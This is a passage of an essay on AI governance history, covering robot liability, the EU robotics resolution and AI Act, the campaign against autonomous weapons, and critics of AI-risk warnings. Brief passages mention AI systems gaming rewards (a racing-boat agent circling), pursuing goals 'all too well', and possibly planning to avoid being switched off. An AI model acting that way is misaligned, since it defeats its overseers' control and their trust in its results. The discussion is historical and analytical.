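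The delivery firm might also have altered a certified robot, say by raising its top speed. In that case, a court would hold a pretrial hearing to determine when the robot stopped matching the certified version. The software company and the manufacturer would keep their protection, and the delivery firm would face strict liability.

The scheme gives companies a reason to seek certification without forcing them to, but that incentive is limited by how much they can lose in a lawsuit. A company with $10 million in assets loses the same amount whether its system causes $10 million of damage or $10 billion, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Scherer acknowledged that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, a stricter system might be necessary, like the American requirement that regulators approve a drug before anyone can sell it.

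### The European Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament was the first Western legislature to attempt a general set of rules for robots. Its legal affairs committee commissioned a paper from two RoboLaw researchers, Bertolini and Palmerini (2014), in *Regulating Robotics*. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, presented a draft. The National Law Review describes the Parliament's eventual resolution as based on RoboLaw's reports.

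Delvaux's draft went further than the final text. It warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and threaten the survival of the species if people failed to prepare. By February 2017, the only part of this warning left was the statement that AI could surpass human intellect "in the long-term". Delvaux had also wanted governments to consider a basic income in case robots destroyed many jobs, but her colleagues removed this. After the vote, she said she was disappointed that they had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market" (Insurance Journal, 2017).

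The European Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017. Its press release gives the vote as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, but its online record of the procedure, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The resolution was a request to the Commission, because only the Commission can propose most European laws. The Commission could refuse but would have to give reasons, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explains.

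The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) called for a European register of advanced robots, limited to the categories that needed one, and asked the Commission to consider creating an agency for robotics and AI. Under the resolution, a smart robot must have at least a minor physical form. A trading program that caused a stock market crash would therefore not count as one, although other parts of the resolution also cover AI.

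The members had not made up their minds on liability. An earlier version, quoted by barnoldlaw (2017), would have applied strict liability as a rule. In the final version they left the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which puts responsibility on whoever is best able to reduce the risk. They asked for compulsory insurance, perhaps paid for by manufacturers, with a fund to compensate victims when no insurance applied. They also suggested that the longer somebody had trained a robot, the more responsibility that person should bear.

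The resolution included a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers and model licences for designers and users. Under the designers' licence, robots should have "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" and be recognisable as robots. Under the users' licence, users may not turn a robot into a weapon. These rules clearly show the influence of the British principles. Members also noted that Asimov's laws must apply to designers, producers and operators, since nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

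The resolution also warns that robotics could concentrate wealth and influence in the hands of a minority. Members asked the Commission to promote open standards, so that buyers would not depend on one company's systems.

Critics doubted whether Europe needed a special law. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reports that one reply to the Parliament was that existing laws on machinery and product safety already applied to robots. This was true, but it did not address the Parliament's main concern, because a robot that meets the safety conditions for sale can still learn to do something harmful later.

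### Electronic persons

The most controversial idea was that, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. This was one item in a list of options for the Commission to study. Delvaux's draft had included the phrase "specific rights and obligations", but the final version has no reference to rights.

Supporters had a practical argument, since companies can own property and be sued without being human. RoboLaw's researchers had concluded that legislators could give robots a similar status if there were ways to register them, give them property and represent them in a dispute. The Parliament's proposed register and compensation funds would have met the first two conditions. A victim could then claim against the robot's own money without having to find out which of several companies had made the mistake.

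A robot might not have enough money to cover the damage it causes, however. If a robot with €200,000 causes €1 million of damage, and the law limits its makers' liability to what they paid in, the victim loses €800,000. Scherer, who mentioned AI personhood as one alternative to his own scheme, thought courts could hold the owners liable if a system had too little money. But then the victim would have to argue in court about the owners, which personhood was supposed to avoid. Bryson had already warned that companies and governments might make robots responsible in place of people.

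In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing the idea. They said it was possible to prove who was liable for a learning robot, and that the proposal overrated even the most advanced machines and owed too much to science fiction. They also objected to each possible legal model. A robot with the status of a human being might acquire rights to dignity, pay or citizenship. One with the status of a company would need people to direct it, but the proposal was for robots with no people behind them. A trust would also need a human trustee to manage the robot.

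The argument about human rights opposed something the Parliament had not asked for. The argument about companies is better, although a supporter could reply that a robot only needs a bank account and a lawyer. Compulsory insurance, which the Parliament had also asked for, would give victims the same money without creating a new kind of person. So electronic personhood would have added little for victims and might have given companies a way to avoid paying.

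### What reached European law

In May 2017 the Commission responded with money for research and plans to review product liability and safety rules. It proposed a general AI law in 2021, and the AI Act came into force in August 2024. Several of the Act's rules resemble what the Parliament had requested, but the resolution may not have been their source.

| Request of 2017 | What became of it |
|---|---|
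| Register of advanced robots | The AI Act requires companies to enter many high-risk AI systems in a European database |
| European agency | The Commission created an AI Office within its own administration |
| Kill switches | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stop it |
| "Black box" recording a robot's decisions | High-risk systems must keep automatic logs |
| Robots recognisable as robots | Companies must generally tell people when they are dealing with an AI |
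| Compulsory insurance and a fund | The AI Act contains neither |
| Electronic persons | Dropped; the Parliament itself rejected legal personality for AI in October 2020 |

The Act covers software as well as robots and classifies systems by how they are used, so a program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk. Legislators also added duties for companies that build general-purpose models, and makers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce large-scale risks. Neither the 2017 resolution nor the Commission's 2021 proposal included such duties, which took shape after ChatGPT made these models famous.

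Those duties have applied since August 2025, and a few outright bans since February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws cover. The stop function that members of the Parliament asked for in 2017 will therefore become compulsory more than ten years later.

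Rules on liability, which the Parliament had wanted to deal with first, made less progress. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused harm. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

A revised product liability directive did pass, and it is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is too complex for her to prove the defect, a court may presume it. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Scherer's pedestrian would therefore have an easier case against a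 company that had ignored the safety rules. This gives companies roughly the incentive Scherer wanted, though without the certificates he proposed.

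## The campaign to ban autonomous weapons

The lawyers' proposals mostly did not cover military uses. The British principles for roboticists made an exception for national security, and the European AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. People who wanted limits on military AI campaigned separately for a treaty. Few of them worried about superintelligence, because the machines they feared only needed to be able to find a target and fire.

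An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so a remotely operated drone does not qualify if its pilot chooses every target. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

The campaign had a precursor in California. In 1981 Severo Ornstein, who had worked on an American air defence system early in his career, and other researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory started a mailing list for people worried about nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). The founders modelled it on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who used their professional standing to oppose nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reconstructs CPSR's history from archives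 and interviews.

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme that cost about $1 billion. It was meant to produce a battle management system for the Navy, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a self-driving vehicle for the Army. A hostile article of the time, *failsafe computing*, described the Army's vehicle as an unmanned tank that could fire its weapons without human guidance.

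Ornstein and two other CPSR members, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, wrote an assessment of the plan, printed in the magazine Computers and People (1985). They argued that any computer system, including AI, may act inappropriately in a situation its designers did not anticipate. Wars are full of such situations, and testing helps only with those the testers think of. DARPA had presented AI as a way to cope with the uncertainty of battle, but the three concluded that nobody should rely on it for decisions that could have devastating consequences.

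Missile defence was the worst case, because DARPA's planners expected it to be so fast that people would have to depend almost entirely on automatic systems, and because nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack. Jon Jacky explained the software problem to a general audience in The Atlantic in June 1985. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of his writings from the period, he says he believes this was the first popular article to do so.

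In internal discussions, often led by Suchman, CPSR's members disagreed about whether to call such weapons wrong or only unreliable. Their early public arguments were mainly technical, which made good use of their expertise, but those arguments would weaken if the technology improved. The group's guidelines ruled out lobbying for particular laws, and after the Cold War it turned to privacy and civil liberties. Strategic Computing ended in 1993 without producing a robot tank for the Army. Suchman later joined the organisation that revived the argument.

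### The modern campaign

The British roboticist Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. The founders feared that armies, which were already flying armed drones by remote control, would next stop using human pilots.

The committee had experts but little political weight. Human Rights Watch had helped win treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In November 2012 it and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published "Losing Humanity", which called for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. The report cited predictions that such weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch, Sharkey's committee and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London.

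Campaigners had one encouraging precedent. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such lasers had become common on battlefields. But a blinding laser is a particular device, which armies could give up while keeping their rangefinders and laser-guided bombs, whereas autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon.

### Law, accountability and dignity

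The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. They also forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch doubted that machines could make either judgment. It imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may recognise her fear and their game, but a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two others with weapons. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder still, because the advantage changes with the battle. A bridge that is worth destroying at the start of an offensive may not matter once the front has moved.

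Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who had done research for the US Army, thought the campaigners were comparing machines with an ideal soldier. He cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He argued that a robot would not panic or want revenge, and that it could hold its fire at the risk of its own destruction.

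Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks a weapon's decision to fire before the weapon can act on it. It blocks any shot that breaks a rule drawn from the laws of war or the mission's orders, and any shot at a target the orders don't require the weapon to attack. If the shot passes, the governor estimates the damage to the surroundings and searches for a way of attacking that would do less.

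The governor can only apply its rules to what the sensors and recognition software detect. If they label a toy gun as a rifle, shooting the person holding it may satisfy every rule. Arkin knew this problem was unsolved and proposed using such robots only for narrow tasks, such as countering snipers, alongside human soldiers. He supported a moratorium until the robots could do better than people. He opposed a ban because it would rule out a technology that might save civilians.

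His comparison with human soldiers is fair, but average error rates do not settle the question, because soldiers make different mistakes while machines running the same software may all make the same one. Even if soldiers wrongly fired in five of every 100 dangerous encounters and machines in only two, software that misclassified wedding guests firing into the air as attackers would repeat the error at every wedding until somebody corrected it.

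Another objection concerned accountability. Sparrow had argued in 2007 that it might be unjust to blame anyone for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon, and "Losing Humanity" examined who might be held responsible. A commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes that he should have foreseen and failed to prevent, but he may have had no way to foresee what the machine would do. Its programmer did not intend the crime. American law largely protects military contractors from lawsuits, and few victims of a foreign war could bring one anyway. Strict liability of the kind Scherer proposed for civilian AI would not solve this problem, because it compensates victims without establishing that anyone is guilty.

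The American government answered that the people who decide to use a weapon remain responsible for using it lawfully. Arkin wanted the operator to accept responsibility explicitly before each mission. That is reasonable when a commander sends an unreliable machine into a crowded market, but when a fault is truly unforeseeable, it would only make the operator a scapegoat. However, armies already use weapons that can fail through hidden defects, and usually nobody goes to prison when an ordinary missile goes astray because of one.

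The argument from dignity applies however well the machine works. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, thought it might be wrong to let machines decide who dies even if they obeyed the law, because a human being should at least have had the chance to deliberate about whether to kill.

Critics replied that landmines and artillery shells do not deliberate about their victims either. The shell is a poor comparison, since a gunner has chosen where to aim it. The landmine is a better one, but most governments have banned anti-personnel landmines. Arkin's point about lives is harder to answer, because if he turned out to be right about the machines, anyone who treated dignity as decisive would have to accept more civilian deaths.

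### Meaningful human control

The campaign needed a standard that diplomats could put into a treaty. In 2013, Article 36, a British group named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons, proposed "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. The people in charge would need adequate information about the target and its surroundings, including why the system had proposed that target. A person would have to start the attack by a positive action, and simply pressing a button whenever a computer prompted it would not be enough. Those who assessed the information and launched the attack would be accountable for the result.

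A drone that flies over a town for a week and shoots any man it sees carrying a rifle would clearly fail the standard, even if its software recognised rifles perfectly. The officer who launches it takes a positive action, but he doesn't know whom it will kill, where or when. He cannot know whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep.

The Phalanx, a gun that many warships carry to shoot down missiles, is a borderline case. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, aims and fires by itself. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the gun's range of about 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so nobody could usefully approve each burst. But the crew chooses when to switch the gun on, knows what is in the surrounding sea and air, and can switch it off. The crew lacks control if each burst counts as an "attack", but may have enough if the attack is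 the whole period the gun is switched on. Article 36's wording did not settle which. In 1991 a Phalanx on one American warship mistakenly fired at a cloud of decoy material released by the battleship *Missouri* and hit the *Missouri*.

Keeping a person in charge of each shot does not guarantee control either. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and too little information to decide well. They trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

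### The American directive

On 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch released "Losing Humanity", the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, one of the first public government policies on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a weaker requirement than the similar-sounding "meaningful human control", because the judgment can come when a commander decides to deploy the weapon, and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the mission.

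The directive required two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve most types of lethal autonomous weapon before formal development began and again before the weapon went into service. They were to check, among other things, that the weapon had passed realistic tests, that operators could understand it and that it complied with the laws of war. The deputy secretary could waive most of this review in cases of urgent military need.

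Three kinds of system did not need the senior review: semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected; supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attack and do not select people as targets; and systems, such as radar jammers, that use non-lethal force against equipment.

Human Rights Watch welcomed the policy as in effect the world's first moratorium on such weapons, but objected that it was temporary and allowed waivers. "Moratorium" was too strong a word, because the directive forbade no type of weapon and let projects go ahead if they satisfied the reviewers. But it did require officials to sign off on a decision, which is more than most calls for caution in this period achieved.

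### Heyns, Geneva and Britain's doubts

In 2013 Heyns asked every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using autonomous weapons until governments agreed on an international framework. His report to the UN Human Rights Council also gave arguments in favour of the weapons, including that robots would not kill out of anger. No major military power declared a moratorium, and Britain opposed the idea, but diplomats now had a UN document to discuss.

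They took the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already had protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States held four days of informal talks in Geneva in May 2014, where Arkin and Sharkey debated each other, and met again in 2015 and 2016. By the end of 2016 the campaign counted 19 governments in favour of a ban, none of them a leading military power. That December the convention's members agreed to set up a formal expert group (United Nations, 2025). Its first meeting slipped from August to November 2017 because some states had not paid their dues.

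Britain told the 2015 meeting that it was "not convinced of the value" of new guidelines or laws. It considered existing law sufficient and said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. Under British military doctrine of 2011, a system counted as autonomous only if it could understand a commander's higher-level intent. No machine of the time could do that, so the promise did not rule out any weapon Britain might soon want to buy.

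The choice of standard makes a large difference to the two weapons described above.

| Standard | Drone that hunts armed men in a town | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36's meaningful human control | Fails | Depends on what counts as one attack |
| US directive of 2012 | Autonomous, and needs senior approval | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |
| British doctrine of 2011 | Merely automated, unless it understands a commander's intent | Merely automated |

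Governments could therefore all reject "killer robots" in the same meeting while agreeing on very little. The European Parliament had fewer reservations, and in February 2014 it passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on weapons that could carry out strikes without human intervention.

### The researchers' letter of July 2015

AI researchers who had signed the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 letter, which asked for no new laws, signed another six months later calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The institute released the new letter on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Its signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years, not decades, and called them the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms.

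The signatories based their case on proliferation. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would not need costly materials that are hard to obtain, so once a major power developed them, others would follow and mass production would make them cheap. The signatories called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and expected them to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. They gave the example of a small armed helicopter that hunts people who fit a description, which would suit assassinations or the killing of a particular ethnic group. Researchers also feared a public backlash against AI as a whole, and compared themselves with chemists and biologists who had supported bans on weapons in their own fields.

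The letter's signatories worried about machines that could tell one person from another, an ability Human Rights Watch had worried they would lack. Arkin's governor would not prevent this danger, because someone planning a massacre would leave it out. The letter also avoided the difficulty over the Phalanx by exempting defensive weapons, although the same drone may be used both to guard a base and to attack a town.

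More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed the open letter, including Russell, Hinton, LeCun, Horvitz and Hassabis, though Musk and Hawking again got most of the headlines. The journalist Evan Ackerman objected in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that no treaty could keep such cheap technology from people who wanted it, and that it would be better to make armed robots behave ethically. He had found the proposal's weak point. As these weapons become cheaper and easier to build, they become more dangerous and a ban becomes harder to enforce, a problem Joy had met with his own proposal. A supporter could reply that a treaty could still close the factories, and that a terrorist who builds ten drones in a garage is less dangerous than one who buys ten thousand from a factory.

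The letter brought the campaign worldwide publicity and the support of people who understood the technology. The letter's effect on governments is hard to detect. The 2016 expert group continued talks that had begun before the letter, and neither Britain nor the United States afterwards supported a ban.

### The talks since 2016

The United States revised its directive in January 2023. It kept the senior review and the phrase about appropriate human judgment, and added the department's ethical principles for AI. The revision also widened the exemption for defensive weapons to cover those that protect uncrewed vehicles and ships. Britain stopped referring to machines that understand intent. Since 2022 its policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify and attack targets, a phrase about as vague as the American one.

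In Geneva, countries have disagreed less over how to define an autonomous weapon than over whether to adopt a treaty. The *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, contains a draft definition of an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, which is close to the American definition of 2012. But the group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single country can block any decision.

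Campaigners turned to the UN General Assembly because it decides by majority vote. In November 2023, 164 states supported its first resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). One government objected that the Geneva group was the "only and best forum", according to the Assembly's record of that year's debate. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 states in favour of another resolution two years later. In it, the Assembly asked the convention's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". These votes put pressure on the Geneva talks but could not oblige anyone to start negotiating.

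The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report significantly watered down but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations. When the convention's review conference met in November, states had still not agreed on the mandate.

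*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) reports that about 100 countries there wanted binding rules, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by the campaigner Løvold (2026), describes how the text was weakened. It began as a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday this was a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the plan was to negotiate an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

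Accounts differ on who was to blame. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia. Diplomats cited in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, thought that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. The same summary lists Britain among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also reports that European and NATO states were willing to accept a new protocol. Britain had at least moved somewhat from its 2015 view that new guidelines had no value.

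The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In 2021, according to Stop Killer Robots, states told the group of experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now it is to elaborate the instrument itself by 2028. After five years of talks, states have agreed only to draft an instrument, and any member can still prevent it from becoming law.

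The technology has moved faster than the talks. Activists say that armed drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have already been used, though not widely, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Armies also use AI to propose targets for people to approve, but these systems don't usually count as autonomous weapons. According to Antena 3, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, but a treaty limited to weapons that fire by themselves would not require them to spend any longer.

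Løvold wants governments that support a ban to pursue it outside the convention, as others did with landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty made that way could contain real prohibitions because the countries opposed to it would have no veto, but they would also be free not to sign. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack.

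## Critics who thought the alarm premature or misdirected

Yann LeCun signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, but he did not share the institutes' urgency about general AI. Notes on one of his talks appear in a LessWrong discussion, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). According to these notes, he thought that human-level AI was not near and that Musk was right to expect important issues once it was. Until then, he thought people should talk about the danger but not act on it. Many AI practitioners held some version of this view. Some think tanks and business groups wanted officials to stop even talking about doomsday, and other critics thought the discussion focused on the wrong dangers.

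### Four ways to ignore the danger

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that completely ignoring the risk from general AI requires confidence in at least one of four claims, all of which they rejected: that general AI is very remote, that it carries no major risk, that little effective work can be done yet, and that it would not matter if machines destroyed humanity.

Ignoring the risk entirely would require confidence that it could be dismissed, but most critics only gave it a low priority, which requires no such confidence. A critic might give even odds that general AI will come within a few decades, that it would then be very dangerous, and that research today could help. She is not confident about any of these, yet she sees only a one in eight chance that the research is both needed and useful. That chance is far too high to ignore when extinction is at stake, but she might still prefer to give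 her money to a malaria charity whose results she can count.

The list is also incomplete. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves mention that doing nothing could be reasonable if the remedies are too burdensome, and they report the argument that later work will be better because researchers will know more about what they are dealing with. The list includes neither reason. It also omits two objections that critics relied on heavily between 2014 and 2016, that the alarm itself does harm and that the risk is real but other problems deserve more attention.

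Hardly anyone argued that human extinction would be acceptable. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis suggested that the fate of one planet's inhabitants does not matter in a galaxy of hundreds of billions of stars, and that more intelligent machines would be better successors. The philosopher Eric Dietrich thought humanity's end would not matter if machines carried on only its good side. Bostrom had pointed out that a civilisation of very intelligent machines might not be conscious and might have no love, humour or friendship. Evidence could not settle the dispute because the two sides disagreed about what is valuable.

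### Mars and the vacuum cleaner

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in hundreds of years people might have settled Mars and polluted it so badly that colonists were dying, but that nobody could do anything useful about that yet. He repeated the comparison in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, and again a year later.

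Ng also made a technical argument, that people learn by a very different method from programs and that AI researchers would have to find it. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. In a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that nearly all the value of deep learning came from examples that people had labelled with the right answer, and that such examples were limited. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data but admitted that nobody could predict when it would come.

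Ng's admission weakens his case, because a breakthrough that nobody can date might be five years away. The language models behind ChatGPT later learned mostly from unlabelled text. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out a weakness in his comparison with Mars. Working on Martian overpopulation would be absurd until several other things had happened, but Ng had not shown that AI safety also had to wait. Russell later suggested a closer comparison, a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

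Ng said he didn't know how to work productively on the problem, but in 2016 Bostrom's institute gave the White House a list of four "shovel ready" research topics, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces. The topics were how to supervise machines that get little feedback, make them accept interruption, stop them from gaming their rewards, and have them learn what people want. X, the research company that grew out of Google, also endorsed the list of problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". So there was work to do, and some of Ng's former colleagues were doing it, though nobody could test whether it would help with a superintelligence decades later.

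In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Rodney Brooks made the fullest case that general AI was remote. He had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and had directed MIT's AI laboratory. He thought people were confusing real progress in recognising patterns with progress towards a mind that wants something. He considered the Roomba perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world, since it comes out on schedule, finds its way around moved furniture and circles over a spot while it detects dirt there. But it doesn't know that houses or people exist. Even a sheep treats people as a special kind of thing, while a Roomba treats them as obstacles. Brooks argued that an AI that set out to harm people would need intentions, a deep understanding of human motives, and hands or tools good enough to outmanoeuvre them.

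Brooks did not expect faster computers to produce these abilities. People had flown winged aircraft for more than a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as birds do, and they did it by working out the mathematics of stalling. He thought each ability a malevolent machine needed would be much harder to build than that. With spectacular luck, he thought, there might be AI with the intentions of a lizard within 30 years, but building a malevolent machine would most likely take centuries.

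He also argued, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), that people overestimated AI because they inferred competence from performance, as they would with a person. Listeners can safely assume that a person who captions a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park also knows whether anyone can eat a Frisbee, but a program of the time could produce the caption without any such knowledge.

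Brooks's argument about dates was weaker. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which the experts' predictions looked no different from other people's and tended to put the event 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will happen, which makes his own estimate of "centuries" a guess too. He took this uncertainty as a reason to relax, but Sotala and Yampolskiy, who reached the same conclusion, took it as a reason to study the danger.

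### Does a dangerous machine have to want something?

Brooks, Ng and the US Chamber of Commerce all treated the fear of AI as a fear that machines would become conscious. Ng said that most people he talked to did not think AI was on a path to consciousness. The Chamber told the White House that people who fear rogue AI assume machines can acquire "a will and consciousness" of their own.

Nate Soares of MIRI replied in his own submission that researchers feared a system might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not quite what its makers meant. Their worries, he wrote, had little to do with machines becoming conscious and rebelling. The Future of Life Institute quoted Russell making the same point.

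Critics who objected that machines lack awareness were answering films and headlines more than the institutes, whose warnings did not depend on it. Wiener's bottle factory would have bankrupted its owner without any awareness, and the program that steered OpenAI's racing boat in circles had no concept of a race. Brooks's Roomba has a goal in the relevant sense, since it keeps circling until the rattling of dirt stops.

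A narrower version of Brooks's argument still holds. A machine that doesn't understand people can do damage by accident, but it can't easily deceive them or plan ways to avoid being switched off. A Roomba is harmless because it understands so little about the world, even though nobody has given it human values. The danger that Omohundro and Bostrom described requires a machine that understands much about its surroundings, so the dispute is again about how soon anyone could build one.

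Other sceptics accepted that general AI was possible but doubted that it would be especially dangerous. Joanna Bryson and a co-author expected ethical and social dangers no worse than those of other technologies. Blay Whitby, a British philosopher of computing, observed that the cleverest people have not generally gained the most authority. The physicist David Deutsch argued that human minds can already reason about anything, so computers could at best speed up the work of testing theories. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that speed might be enough, because a machine that thought only twice as fast as a person would beat that person at any mental task with a deadline. Whitby's comparison also left out that a machine, unlike a clever person, could copy itself. These disagreements were about facts that nobody could have checked at the time.

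### What the professional societies told the White House

In June 2016 the White House asked the public how the United States should prepare for AI. The White House (2016) later announced that it had received 161 responses. They are collected in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and range from one person's welcome for "our new artificial overlords" (spelling corrected) to long memoranda.

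AAAI replied that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. It gave no figure, and a survey of its fellows that autumn left it unclear how to interpret their doubts. AAAI blamed celebrities from outside the field, and successes at narrow tasks such as the board game Go, for a false belief that machines already had general intelligence. It did not want research curtailed because of "false perceptions of threat".

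In the same submission, AAAI called safety research urgent. It wrote that AI researchers had not always attended to the risks of high-stakes decisions, and it wanted a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" created and funded. It saw losing control of an AI as no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. It wanted research on making AI robust to things its designers had not modelled, and on keeping systems safe while they go on learning after release. Most of this also appears in the research agenda that Russell and his colleagues had written for the Future of Life Institute.

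AAAI doubted superintelligence but was more open to new government rules for AI in use than Soares's institute, which feared superintelligence. Machines can make decisions faster, and about more things at once, than people can monitor, as traders had already discovered in the financial markets. Wiener had worried about this in 1960. AAAI thought the government should consider limiting the speed and scale of decisions in some settings so that people could keep control. Soares recommended "against broad regulatory interventions" and asked for technical research instead.

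The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. It also objected that the alarm could lead people to overestimate AI, use it carelessly where it didn't belong, and turn against the research when it disappointed them. The group wanted officials to consult AI researchers before making decisions. Like those urging caution, it asked for money to make AI more reliable.

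Critics who said general AI was decades away did not contradict the institutes, which mostly claimed that it might come this century. The two sides agreed on more of the facts than their tone suggests, but disagreed about whether a danger that might be decades off should affect what people do now. That depends on how long the remedy would take as well as on when the danger would arrive.

### The harm that alarm might do

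The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that promotes technology, campaigned openly against the warnings. In June 2015 it held a debate on whether superintelligent computers were a threat to humanity, with Russell, Soares and its own president, Robert Atkinson, on the panel. The following January it gave its annual Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. It had Musk and Hawking in mind. Atkinson argued that societies would get the full benefit of AI only by accelerating its development, and that policymakers had to resist "an AI techno-panic".

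"Luddite" was a poor description of these people. Musk had just helped to found an AI laboratory, Russell had spent his career in AI, and the open letter of January 2015 contained no call to slow down. Atkinson's objection applies better to Joy or to Wilson's treaty.

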